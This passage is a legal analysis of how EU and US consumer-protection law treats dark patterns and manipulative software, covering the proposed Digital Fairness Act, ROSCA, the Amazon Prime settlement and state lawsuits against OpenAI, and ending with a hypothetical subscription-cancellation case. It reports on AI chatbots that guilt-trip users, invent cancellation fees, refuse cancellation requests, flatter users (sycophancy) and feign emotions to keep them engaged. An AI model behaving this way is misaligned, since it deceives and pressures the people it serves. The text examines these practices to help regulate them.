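A regulator first asks whether a trader is dealing with a consumer, meaning a person acting outside their trade or profession. The trader's conduct must also be a commercial practice, which includes almost anything a trader does in direct connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product. According to the European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Directive covers conduct before, during and after a transaction. It therefore applies to cancellation pages as well as sales pages. It also binds traders outside the EU who target consumers inside it.

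The regulator then checks the blacklist in the Directive's Annex I. Practices on this list are unfair in all circumstances, so nobody has to show that they influenced anyone. One entry covers falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time in order to get an immediate decision. The countdown clock fits this entry closely. Another entry covers explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. A cancellation chatbot that wrote "I'll lose my job if you leave" would come close, but cancelling isn't quite the same as refusing to buy, and a court might not apply the entry.

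A practice that fits no entry is still misleading if it gives false information, presents true information deceptively or leaves out something important, and if the average consumer would probably decide differently as a result. Intent doesn't matter. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company gave a customer the wrong end date for a billing period, and he relied on it to time his cancellation. The Court of Justice held that this was a misleading practice even if the mistake was unintentional and affected nobody else. The same reasoning would probably apply to a company whose chatbot invents a cancellation fee.

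A practice can also be aggressive without containing anything false. It must use harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice, and make them likely to decide differently as a result. Under the Directive, regulators should consider whether the trader is persistent, exploits a misfortune it knows about, or makes it onerous to end a contract. These factors fit subscription traps well. Undue influence requires the trader to exploit a position of power over the consumer, which a single guilt-tripping message may not do.

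Finally, a general clause covers conduct that is not blacklisted, misleading or aggressive. Such conduct is unfair if it falls short of the care and good faith that consumers can reasonably expect and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's behaviour. Unlike Article 5 of the AI Act, the Directive does not require significant harm, so tricking a customer into paying €30 for three unwanted months can be enough.

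None of these steps depends on how a company built its software, though the code can be useful evidence. A line that resets a countdown clock on every visit proves that the deadline was false, and a training score that rewarded retention may help explain why a chatbot keeps pleading with users to stay. Under the general clause, a regulator might also ask whether the company checked what its chatbot was telling people, but it could ask the same about an employee's untested script.

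The Directive's breadth makes it slow to apply. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, accepts in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that existing law often prohibits deceptive designs already. These designs have spread anyway, which Domínguez de Olazábal blames partly on the complex legal assessments regulators need to prove unfairness.

### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

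Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It protects all users, including businesses, whether or not a sale takes place, and it doesn't mention AI.

Two limits make Article 25 much narrower in practice than the Directive, even though it sounds broader. First, it binds only online platforms, which are services that store information for their users and make it public at their request. Social networks, marketplaces and app stores qualify, though most small companies are exempt. A shop that sells only its own goods does not qualify, and a companion app whose conversations stay private probably doesn't either. Article 25 is therefore unlikely to cover the manipulative goodbyes that De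 Freitas and colleagues recorded.

Article 25 also excludes practices already covered by the Directive or by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A false countdown on a marketplace is a commercial practice, so it falls under the Directive instead of Article 25. A consent banner that hides the "Decline" button normally falls under the GDPR. Platforms make most of their money from sales, advertising and personal data, so the exclusion takes a large share of what people call dark patterns out of Article 25.

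In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy its blue "verified" badge without a meaningful identity check. The badge misled other users about whose posts they were reading, although X wasn't selling those users anything.

The Directive protects "transactional decisions", and the scope of Article 25 depends on how one reads that term. If continuing to scroll is such a decision, the Directive covers much of what keeps people on a social network, which leaves less for Article 25 to cover.

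### What falls between these laws

The table compares the two existing rules with Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act, its general ban on manipulative interfaces.

| Practice | Directive | Article 25 | Proposed Article 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false countdown on a shop's own website | Yes | No, because the shop is not a platform | Yes |
| The same countdown on an online marketplace | Yes | No, because the Directive covers it | Probably |
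| A social network that hides its form for reporting illegal posts | Doubtful | Yes | Unclear |
| A software company that pressures a small business into renewing | No | Only on a platform's interface | No |
| An employer's scheduling app that makes staff feel guilty for refusing extra shifts | No | No | No |
| A campaign group's website with a false deadline for signing a petition | No | No | No |

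The Digital Fairness Act would not help the small business, the employees or the people signing the petition, because they are not consumers dealing with a trader. Its new rules apply only "to the extent that such practices qualify as B2C commercial practices" (B2C means business-to-consumer).

The GDPR can fill part of the gap. If the scheduling app uses staff records to work out who finds it hardest to refuse, the employer needs a lawful basis for using the data that way. If it sends everyone the same scripted message, such as "Your colleagues are counting on you", data protection law offers much less protection because the wording doesn't depend on anyone's personal data. Article 5 of the AI Act applies outside trade, but only to AI systems and only where significant harm is likely. An employee who receives the scripted message would have to rely on national employment law, which may not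 help.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The proposal, COM(2026) 1100, would repeal the Directive and re-enact its substance as a regulation, which applies directly across the EU instead of through 27 sets of national law. It would also add a chapter on "digital fairness". The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) counts nearly twenty new obligations in that chapter, on subjects including influencer marketing, in-game currencies and personalised pricing. Any breach of the chapter would automatically be an unfair commercial practice.

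Article 10 would forbid traders to build or run online interfaces in ways "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or likely to materially distort their economic behaviour in other ways. The wording resembles that of Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, including the shop with the countdown clock.

Because "manipulate" is an alternative to "deceive", a regulator could act against a guilt trip that contains no false statement. It would not have to identify a position of power, as it must to prove undue influence under the current Directive. The test also concerns what an interface is likely to do, so a company could not escape it by showing that an algorithm rather than a human designed the layout. The test applies less clearly to a chatbot's replies than to a page layout, but a company that makes customers argue with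 a chatbot before they can cancel is arguably operating its interface manipulatively.

A new part of the blacklist would ban ten deceptive designs outright. Domínguez de Olazábal names three of them: fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) says the proposal would also ban false claims that a product is almost sold out. All of these appear on the screen, so a regulator could often check for them without seeing the code.

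Only the EU's legislature can currently change the blacklist. Article 10(3) would let the European Commission add or modify deceptive designs by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. New tricks appear faster than the EU passes laws, so this power could matter as much as the initial ten entries. But the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over whether new outright bans count as essential.

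The proposal would also settle the question about scrolling, since Article 3(3) would make continuing to use a service a transactional decision. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative goodbyes kept people talking but did not make them buy anything during the chat. Today, a companion app company could try to argue that such goodbyes do not affect a transactional decision. The new wording would make that argument very hard to defend.

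### Fines and the start date

When national authorities act together on a cross-border case, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in the member states concerned, or at least €2 million if no turnover figures are available. The proposal would keep those levels and let the European Commission itself investigate the most widespread infringements and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

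If a company had a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, including €300 million from the member states concerned, national authorities would need to be able to fine it at least €12 million, and the European Commission could fine it up to €120 million. The maximum for violating Article 5 of the AI Act would be €140 million, so a regulator would give up little in potential penalties by choosing the consumer rule.

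These powers also help explain why the European Commission wants a regulation rather than a directive. The Commission can directly enforce only provisions that apply directly, and a directive's provisions do not. Central enforcement would also depend on a second proposal, a revised regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities.

The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force. That date is not yet known, because Parliament and the Council have not taken positions. According to a timetable cited by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) in *Digitalregeln*, a German collection of expert comments, the Act would apply in full by 2030 at the latest. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls 12 months short for a law that would require companies to redesign interfaces across the consumer internet. Until the Act applies, the Directive remains in force.

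### Software that buys things by itself

Part of the proposal does depend on the kind of software involved. According to the paraphrase in *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a Legal 500 article by the law firm William Fry, Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can carry out actions and make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. This definition is separate from the AI Act's and does not depend on whether the software infers anything.

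It may therefore cover shopping tools built on fixed rules, such as a program that orders more coffee whenever fewer than ten capsules are left and the price is below €5. People wrote the whole rule, so the program is not an AI system under the AI Act. But it can conclude a contract while its owner is asleep, which seems to make it an automated system. A chatbot that can recommend coffee but not buy it is an AI system, though probably not an automated one.

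The definition depends on legal effects and the absence of human intervention, and the coffee program's order has both. A company would therefore have a weak argument that the program makes no decision because its owner decided everything when setting it up. The background to the proposal also favours a broad reading. Freshfields' *Digital fitness check and digital fairness act part 6 automated contracting* notes that the European Commission's earlier review of consumer law, the Fitness Check, used "automated contracting" for AI and for smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreed terms automatically, usually by fixed rules. The proposal's recitals confirm that AI systems are included, even under human oversight, but that doesn't mean that other software is excluded.

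Article 26 would apply to traders that offer automated systems to consumers, except in financial services. When people first use such a system, they must choose between three settings:

- They confirm every contract.
- They confirm only contracts that meet criteria they have set, such as a price limit.
- They let the system buy without asking.

Consumers can change the setting at any time. If they have chosen to confirm a contract, the system must show them the key information before they commit. They keep their consumer rights even if the system buys without asking.

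The strictest duty concerns conflicts of interest. If the system's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest involving the merchant, the system must disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever setting the consumer chose. For example, if a coffee brand pays the provider a commission, the system could still propose that brand but could not order it without the consumer's confirmation. It is less clear whether a retailer's own assistant has a conflict simply because the retailer profits from every sale it proposes. If so, the assistant could never buy from the retailer's shop without asking.

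Article 26 is a technology rule, but the definition it relies on depends on what the software can do for its user, not on how it works internally. The question is then whether the software can bind someone to a contract by itself, which is simpler and avoids the argument over inference.

Article 27 would relax some information duties when both sides of a transaction are automated, presumably because software has no use for a notice written for human readers. It is less clear what happens when a page misleads the buyer's software. Tamim (2025), in *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*, reported on a paper in which the law professor Christoph Busch urged legislators to cover AI agents explicitly in the law instead of assuming that a human makes every purchase. Article 10 protects consumers from deceptive interfaces, but if a false stock warning leads a shopping agent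 to overpay, the consumer loses money without having seen the warning. A court could treat deceiving the agent as deceiving the consumer, but stating this in the final text would be safer.

### Disputes over the proposal's scope

Before the proposal appeared, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) argued that a new law would duplicate existing rules and rested on a mistaken belief that technology companies need special regulation. It said that consumer law already covers manipulative design and false urgency, and that its general principles can adapt to new practices without constant revision. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*, a briefing on the plans, reports that TikTok also saw very little need for further rules, while consumer organisations wanted tighter ones. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026) supports the proposal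 on behalf of those organisations.

The European Commission partly agrees with the industry. Its Fitness Check found that the Directive was still relevant and that its principle-based rules had worked, but it also found gaps, legal uncertainty and diverging national interpretations. The existing law can cover dark patterns such as the countdown clock, for which the blacklist has had a suitable entry for two decades, but the ban has not removed them from the web. Repeating it would achieve little by itself. There is a stronger case for using the new law to address open pressure, which the current Directive covers less clearly, and to centralise enforcement.

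Other critics think the proposal focuses too much on digital markets. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, call the Act's title a misnomer, because the regulation would govern unfair practices offline too. They also object that the European Commission could update only the digital part of the blacklist. If a gym found a new way to obstruct members who try to cancel, the Commission could ban the online version by delegated act, but would need new legislation to ban the paper version outright. Sibony and colleagues would extend the Commission's power to update to the whole list.

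The European Commission gives two reasons for a digital chapter: the Directive predates personalisation, influencer marketing and in-app purchases, and digital technology lets unfair practices reach consumers at scale. These reasons justify having the chapter, but they don't really explain why the power to update the blacklist should be limited to digital practices.

Sibony and colleagues list technology neutrality among the matters that still need careful study, and haven't concluded that the proposal lacks it. Article 10 treats learned systems and fixed-rule software alike, but not websites and paper forms. Article 17, on addictive design, is less neutral because it lists certain interactions with AI alongside autoplay, endless scrolling and rewards for daily use. A fully scripted companion app might fall outside the AI item even if it kept people talking just as long as one that uses AI,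 although Article 10 could still apply.

According to Busch and colleagues' collection, existing laws such as the Digital Services Act would take precedence over the proposed Digital Fairness Act where they overlap. But Article 25 of the Digital Services Act does not apply to practices covered by the Directive, and the proposal would turn references to the Directive into references to the new regulation. For a false countdown on a marketplace, each law could therefore appear to give precedence to the other. The sensible reading is that Article 25 excludes the practice, so there is no overlap and the Digital Fairness Act applies, but legislators could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that says so.

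Domínguez de Olazábal's main complaint is that the proposal leaves too much work to users. For addictive features, Article 17 mostly requires companies to let users turn them off. The European Commission considered having these features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Yet among respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that people opt in. That group already favoured regulation, so the figure is weak evidence of what consumers in general want. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made a real choice difficult to exercise. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, makes the same comparison about one of the proposed rules, and notes that some of the restrictions would protect only minors.

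## US rules that apply with or without AI

Two federal statutes cover much of the conduct on the EU's blacklist of unfair practices, although the United States has no federal blacklist of its own. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010 regulates subscriptions sold online. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces both. States also have their own consumer protection laws, which state attorneys general began using against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2026.

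### Deception, unfairness and subscriptions

A practice is deceptive under Section 5 if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. The countdown clock easily meets this test because the offer doesn't end when the clock runs out, and a deadline is likely to affect whether people buy.

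A practice can also be unfair without containing anything false. It must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and the injury must outweigh any benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC has said since 1980 that a small harm to many people can be substantial. For guilt trips, the difficult condition is showing that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, because a company can argue that customers were free to ignore the message and press "Cancel". That argument is much weaker if the button is hard to find, or if a chatbot keeps making emotional appeals instead of processing the request.

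ROSCA applies to online sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying, as with free trials that turn into paid subscriptions. The seller must:

1. disclose all material terms clearly before taking the customer's billing information,
2. get the customer's express informed consent before charging them, and
3. provide a simple way to stop the recurring charges.

These requirements cover what customers see, what they agree to and what they must do to cancel, so like Section 5, they apply whatever kind of software a company uses. ROSCA also gives the FTC stronger remedies. The agency can seek civil penalties for a first violation, which it generally can't do under Section 5 alone, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made refunds harder to obtain without a statute like ROSCA.

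### The Amazon Prime case

In June 2023 the FTC sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership for free delivery and video streaming. The complaint was about ordinary web pages. The FTC alleged that Amazon offered Prime several times during checkout and made the option to buy without joining harder to find. It also alleged that some buttons that completed a purchase enrolled the customer in Prime without clearly saying so.

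Leaving Amazon Prime was harder than joining. Amazon internally called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. The FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Along the way, Amazon offered members discounts and other reasons to stay. It simplified the process shortly before the FTC sued.

The FTC argued that these designs violated all three of ROSCA's requirements, and that charging people who had not agreed to join was also unfair under Section 5. It accused executives, including two vice presidents named in Willkie's *FTC reaches historic $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon* (2025), of knowingly misleading consumers. It alleged that Amazon's leaders had slowed or rejected clearer designs because those designs hurt profits. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to show a ROSCA violation, but such evidence matters because civil penalties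 depend on what a company knew or should have known.

Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had violated ROSCA by taking billing information before disclosing Prime's terms. A jury was due to decide the remaining claims in a trial of about 30 days, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), but the parties settled in the first week, on 25 September 2025. Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion civil penalty and up to $1.5 billion in refunds. The penalty was the largest for violating an FTC rule. FOX 13 News' *Amazon to pay $2.5B for tricking customers into Prime memberships, FTC alleges* (2025) called it the largest fine in the agency's history, but Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019.

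The refunds covered people who had joined through certain checkout pages between June 2019 and June 2025 without realising it, or who had tried and failed to cancel. About 35 million customers were affected, and each could receive up to $51, according to CFJC Today's *Amazon To Pay $2.5 Billion For Tricking Millions Of People* (2025). Prime cost $14.99 a month, so the maximum refund covered less than four months of membership. A loss of that size would probably not be significant harm to any one customer under the EU AI Act, even if an AI system had designed every page, but millions of such losses supported one of the largest consumer protection settlements ever under American law.

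Amazon must now give customers a clear button to decline Prime and let them cancel by the same method they used to join. An independent monitor will check its compliance. Amazon said these terms largely matched what it had already been doing for several years, California Insider reported. The company did not admit wrongdoing, and the jury never decided whether the Iliad cancellation process was "simple", so the case is less useful as a precedent than its size suggests. The settlement may not deter a company as large as Amazon, since it equaled about 19 days of its subscription revenue at the time.

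### The missing click-to-cancel rule

ROSCA doesn't define a "simple" cancellation method. The FTC tried to fill this gap in 2024 with its click-to-cancel rule, which would have required cancelling to be no harder than signing up. The rule would also have barred companies from making customers talk to a chatbot or an employee to cancel if they hadn't had to do so to subscribe. This would have covered many cancellation chatbots, whether they followed a script or used machine learning.

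A federal appeals court struck down the rule in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis that the law requires for rules with large economic effects, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) explains. Because the problem was procedural, the FTC could adopt similar requirements again. In February 2026 it restored the previous rule, which dates from 1973 and applies to product-of-the-month plans, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026).

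Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026) reports that the FTC started again on 11 March 2026 by asking the public whether and how to amend the old rule, with comments due by 13 April. It is unconfirmed whether the FTC has since proposed a new text. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in 2025 that winning court cases protects consumers better than spending years writing a rule and then defending it. For now, companies have to work out what "simple" means from ROSCA and past settlements, and also follow state laws on automatic renewals.

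### Dark patterns in state privacy laws

Section 7004 of California's privacy regulations adds specific requirements to the state's effect-based definition of a dark pattern. When a business asks for consent or offers a privacy choice, the method must be easy to understand and use, give people symmetrical options, and avoid confusing wording and designs that interfere with their choice. A cookie banner with the buttons "Accept All" and "More Information" fails because refusing takes more steps than accepting. A banner offering "Accept All" and "Decline All" would be symmetrical.

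Under the regulations, a company's intent is relevant but not decisive. An interface can be a dark pattern if the company learns of its effect and doesn't fix it, and deliberate ignorance also counts against the company. This approach to intent works well for learned systems. If optimisation software chose a faint "Decline" button because it led more people to accept, the company can't defend itself just by saying that no designer wanted to mislead anyone.

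California's privacy agency has enforced the symmetry requirement. In March 2025 it fined the carmaker Honda $632,500 for several violations, including a cookie tool that required two steps to refuse advertising cookies but only one to accept them.

Colorado and Connecticut define dark patterns in almost the same words as California, and Connecticut adds any practice that the FTC calls a dark pattern. These definitions seem broad enough to cover the countdown clock, but they matter mostly because the same privacy laws say that agreement obtained through a dark pattern is not consent. A company that needed consent to use someone's data therefore has no right to use it, but if the company didn't need consent, the dark pattern usually has no consequence under these laws.

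If the cancellation chatbot makes a customer feel guilty until they agree to let the company use their health data for a new purpose, that consent may be invalid. If the same message persuades them to pay for another month, the privacy law doesn't cover the payment. California's rule is even narrower because businesses can often sell adults' data without asking for consent, until the person objects. The limited scope is understandable, since legislators were writing privacy laws and general consumer law already covered purchases.

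### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies mainly on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which doesn't require the state to prove that ChatGPT meets any definition of AI. EPIC said of the case that no law exempts AI.

Many of Florida's allegations concern safety. The state accuses OpenAI of promoting ChatGPT as safe and reliable even though it gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged suicide and helped people plan violence. Other allegations are closer to manipulation. Florida claims that ChatGPT has features that promote compulsive use, and that it falsely presents itself as having human emotions to earn users' trust and keep them engaged. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, including those where OpenAI should have known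 its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

In one respect, unfairness is also easier to prove under Florida's law than under Section 5. According to the complaint, a practice that goes against established public policy can be unfair if it is unethical or oppressive, even if it doesn't substantially injure consumers. This gives the state more room to challenge emotional manipulation that causes no financial loss, but makes it harder for companies to know what is prohibited.

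More states followed:

| State | Filed in 2026 | Main allegations |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | False safety claims, features that promote compulsive use, and collecting children's data without parental consent |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | 14 October, in separate suits | False safety claims, harm to children, and encouraging dependency |
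| California | Mid-November | Deceptive safety claims, and AI models that could endanger the public |
| Oregon | Mid-November | Endangering children and misleading the public about safety |

Texas has also sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Unlike the state's ban on AI systems that encourage self-harm or violence, its consumer law offers a way to challenge those harms without proving that OpenAI intended them.

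The eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the plaintiffs mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. The plaintiffs also cite the models' sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree with users, as evidence that OpenAI manipulated people to increase engagement.

The states have reason to focus on safety claims. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and a judge later added $567 million, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). But this approach works best against companies that advertise their products as safe. If a companion app made no such claims, a state would have to show that the app's guilt trips were deceptive or unfair, which is a less familiar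 argument.

As of December 2026, no court is confirmed to have decided any of the state cases on the merits. A federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court, as *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported in September. Later that month, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users and will keep improving them.

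### What the FTC has done about chatbots

In September 2025, as part of a study, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and make money from chatbots that act as companions. The orders did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. Whether the FTC has since brought a case over a companion chatbot's emotional tactics is unconfirmed.

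The FTC has used Section 5 against false claims about AI. In August 2026 it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over an "Active Listening" marketing service that they had sold as AI-powered (FTC, 2026). In such cases, the FTC has to show that the sales claims were misleading, whatever software the company used.

The FTC may also use Section 5 against companies that change their AI to comply with state laws. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that in July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement warning that companies could deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs for this reason. Removing guilt trips from a companion chatbot seems unlikely to mislead anyone. Still, the proposal illustrates a risk of broad behaviour rules: their effect depends heavily on the enforcer's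 priorities.

### Where the cases against chatbots are weakest

Proof may be the states' biggest problem. Florida's complaint cites a survey in which 23% of teenagers who used AI chatbots said they had felt manipulated or pressured. The survey covered chatbots in general, so it can't show what ChatGPT did. The complaint also cites a four-week study in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, but lonely people may use it more. OpenAI's own statements are stronger evidence. In April 2025 the company admitted that an update to its GPT-4o model had made replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

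Some of the safety claims may be too vague to be deceptive. A court could treat a statement that safety is "core to our mission" as a general aspiration, while a promise to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers is easier to test. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the incidents in the October suits may all predate the version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August. That timing could make a court less willing to order further changes, though it wouldn't excuse past violations.

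OpenAI is also likely to argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers ChatGPT's replies. This defence should be weak against the claims about advertising, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, but stronger where a state objects to what the chatbot said to a user. Courts have not settled the issue. In May 2025 a federal judge in a private suit against Character.AI declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech. The same defence is now in dispute in a case over a shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

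In suits over the same shooting, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company isn't liable for other people's crimes, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The product argument would help OpenAI less against Florida's consumer protection claims, because the state's law covers services as well as goods. The argument about other people's crimes could still make it harder to blame OpenAI for the most serious harms.

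Consumer protection laws generally apply only to trade or commerce, and many people use ChatGPT for free. Florida's law defines trade or commerce to include providing a service "by sale, rental, or otherwise", and the state argues that free users give valuable data in exchange. The wording favours Florida, as does the fact that OpenAI's free version attracts customers to its paid one. Free users may find it harder to sue for themselves in some states. In Texas, for example, people generally must have bought or leased something, or tried to, before they can sue under the state's main consumer protection law.

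## A worked case: one cancellation process built in five ways

Imagine a company called Ladle that sells a recipe subscription for €12 a month. Joining takes one click, but customers who try to leave face a process designed to stop them, and 10,000 of them each lose €36 paying for three more months they didn't want. Ladle could produce the same result with very different kinds of software, only some of which count as AI.

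The company is invented, but difficulty cancelling subscriptions is common. Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act* summarises surveys that the European Commission used in its review of consumer law. In those surveys, 69% of consumers found cancelling a subscription technically difficult, and 34% managed to cancel only after a long time, even though they were paying monthly.

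### The five builds

1. A programmer writes a countdown clock beside the words "Stay now to keep your €12 price". The price is always €12, and the clock restarts on every visit.
2. Staff run an A/B test of two layouts. On the plain layout, 60% of people who open the page go on to cancel. On the other, which has a bright "Keep my plan" button and a pale grey link for leaving, only 42% do. Staff choose the second layout and a programmer fixes it in the code.
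3. A logistic regression, fitted to past customers' records, estimates how likely each person is to give up if cancelling takes longer. Anyone above 50% has to click through four extra pages. Everyone else can cancel in two clicks.
4. A learning algorithm chooses one of six screens for each customer. Employees wrote all six, including the false countdown and a message that reads "Our small team will be heartbroken". The algorithm receives a reward whenever someone stays, so it gradually learns which screen works on whom.
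5. A language model replies to everyone who asks to leave. It argues and pleads, sometimes invents a cancellation fee, and cancels the subscription only after several refusals.

In this example, each build costs the same 10,000 customers the same €36. For the American laws, the example uses an identical company that sells the subscription in the states concerned.

### Which builds are AI

In this table, "clear" means that there is no serious argument for the other answer, even if no court has ruled on the point.

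| Build | EU AI Act | OECD definition | Texas and California | Utah: generative AI? | Colorado: automated decision-making technology? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Countdown | No (clear) | No (clear) | No (clear) | No (clear) | No (clear) |
| 2. Tested layout | No (clear) | No (clear) | No (clear) | No (clear) | No (clear) |
| 3. Logistic regression | Disputed | Yes (clear) | Probably yes (disputed) | No (clear) | Probably yes (disputed) |
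| 4. Learning algorithm | Yes (clear) | Yes (clear) | Yes (clear) | No (clear) | Probably yes (disputed) |
| 5. Language model | Yes (clear) | Yes (clear) | Yes (clear) | Yes (clear) | Disputed |

The tested layout is not AI in the EU, even counting the software that ran the test. The European Commission excludes systems intended solely for hypothesis testing, and Ladle's test only compared cancellation rates in two groups before people decided what to do. The answer could be different if the testing tool had automatically sent more and more visitors to the layout that kept them subscribed, because it would then have been learning from rewards, much like build 4.

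Build 3 is the hardest to classify under the AI Act. The Commission's examples of AI include fraud detection systems trained on labelled transactions. Ladle's regression learns in the same way, from customers labelled by whether they left or gave up cancelling. The Commission also says that a recommendation becomes a decision if software applies it automatically, and no employee at Ladle checks who gets the extra pages.

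However, the Commission's guidelines contain an unclear exclusion for logistic regression. When the guidelines first appeared, Bertuzzi's *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (2025) reported that they excluded systems based on this method, while Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) concluded only that they could exclude them. Ladle should therefore record the answer as disputed and plan for the possibility that the regression is AI.

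The learning algorithm in build 4 is a clearer case, because the Commission lists personalised content recommendations among the uses of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). A much simpler version, which only calculated which screen had the lowest average cancellation rate and showed it to everyone, might not qualify, because Ladle could argue that it was a simple prediction system.

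Only the language model counts as generative AI under Utah law, because none of the other builds holds an unscripted conversation. Whether a build counts as AI under Colorado law makes no practical difference, because keeping a recipe subscription is not one of the important decisions that trigger duties under that law.

### Which rules apply to each build

| Build | AI Act's manipulation bans | AI rules in the US states compared | EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | FTC Act and ROSCA |
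|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Countdown | No, because it is not AI | None | Yes, because false deadlines are blacklisted | Yes, because it is deceptive |
| 2. Tested layout | No, because it is not AI | None | Probably, because it obstructs leaving | Probably, if cancelling is not "simple" |
| 3. Logistic regression | Probably not, because the harm is too small | None | Probably, because of the extra pages | Probably, for customers who get the extra pages |
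| 4. Learning algorithm | Probably not, because the harm is too small | None | Yes for the countdown; arguable for the guilt message | Yes for the countdown; arguable for the guilt message |
| 5. Language model | Probably not, because the harm is too small | Utah's disclosure rules, and possibly Washington's limits for minors from 2027 | Yes for the invented fee; arguable for the pleading | Yes for the invented fee; probably for the refusals to cancel |

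The AI-specific bans on manipulation probably wouldn't stop any of the five builds. The Texas ban doesn't apply because Ladle wants subscription fees and doesn't intend to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. The companion chatbot laws generally exempt customer service, although Washington's might cover some versions of build 5.

The AI Act does impose a separate duty on the provider of build 5, which must design the chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI. Ladle could meet that duty with one line at the top of the chat and keep pleading with customers not to cancel.

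The general rules apply to all five builds, though a breach would be easiest to prove for the countdown. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* explains that the Directive does not expressly ban every barrier to cancellation, but that official guidance on it calls for cancelling to be as easy as subscribing. Ladle's layout would probably not meet that standard, because people can join in one click but must find a pale link to cancel.

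Ladle's own A/B test would help a regulator. The second layout cut cancellations by 18 percentage points, which is good evidence that the design changes people's decisions. This doesn't prove that the design is unfair, since an honest discount might have had the same effect. The regulator would also have to explain what is wrong with the page.

In build 3, some customers can cancel in two clicks, so Ladle can't claim that the four extra pages are technically necessary. But an inspector who tried to cancel only once might never see those pages, so they would need to test several accounts or demand the company's records. In build 4, a regulator can read all six screens in advance but needs the logs to find out who saw which one.

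The language model's invented fee is easier to challenge than its pleading. Inside Privacy lists "confirmshaming", repeated emotional prompts that unjustifiably pressure people to reconsider, among the practices the Directive may prohibit. Ladle could reply that a guilt trip is not undue influence because the chatbot has no real power over the customer, but that argument is weaker here because the customer can't cancel until the chatbot allows it.

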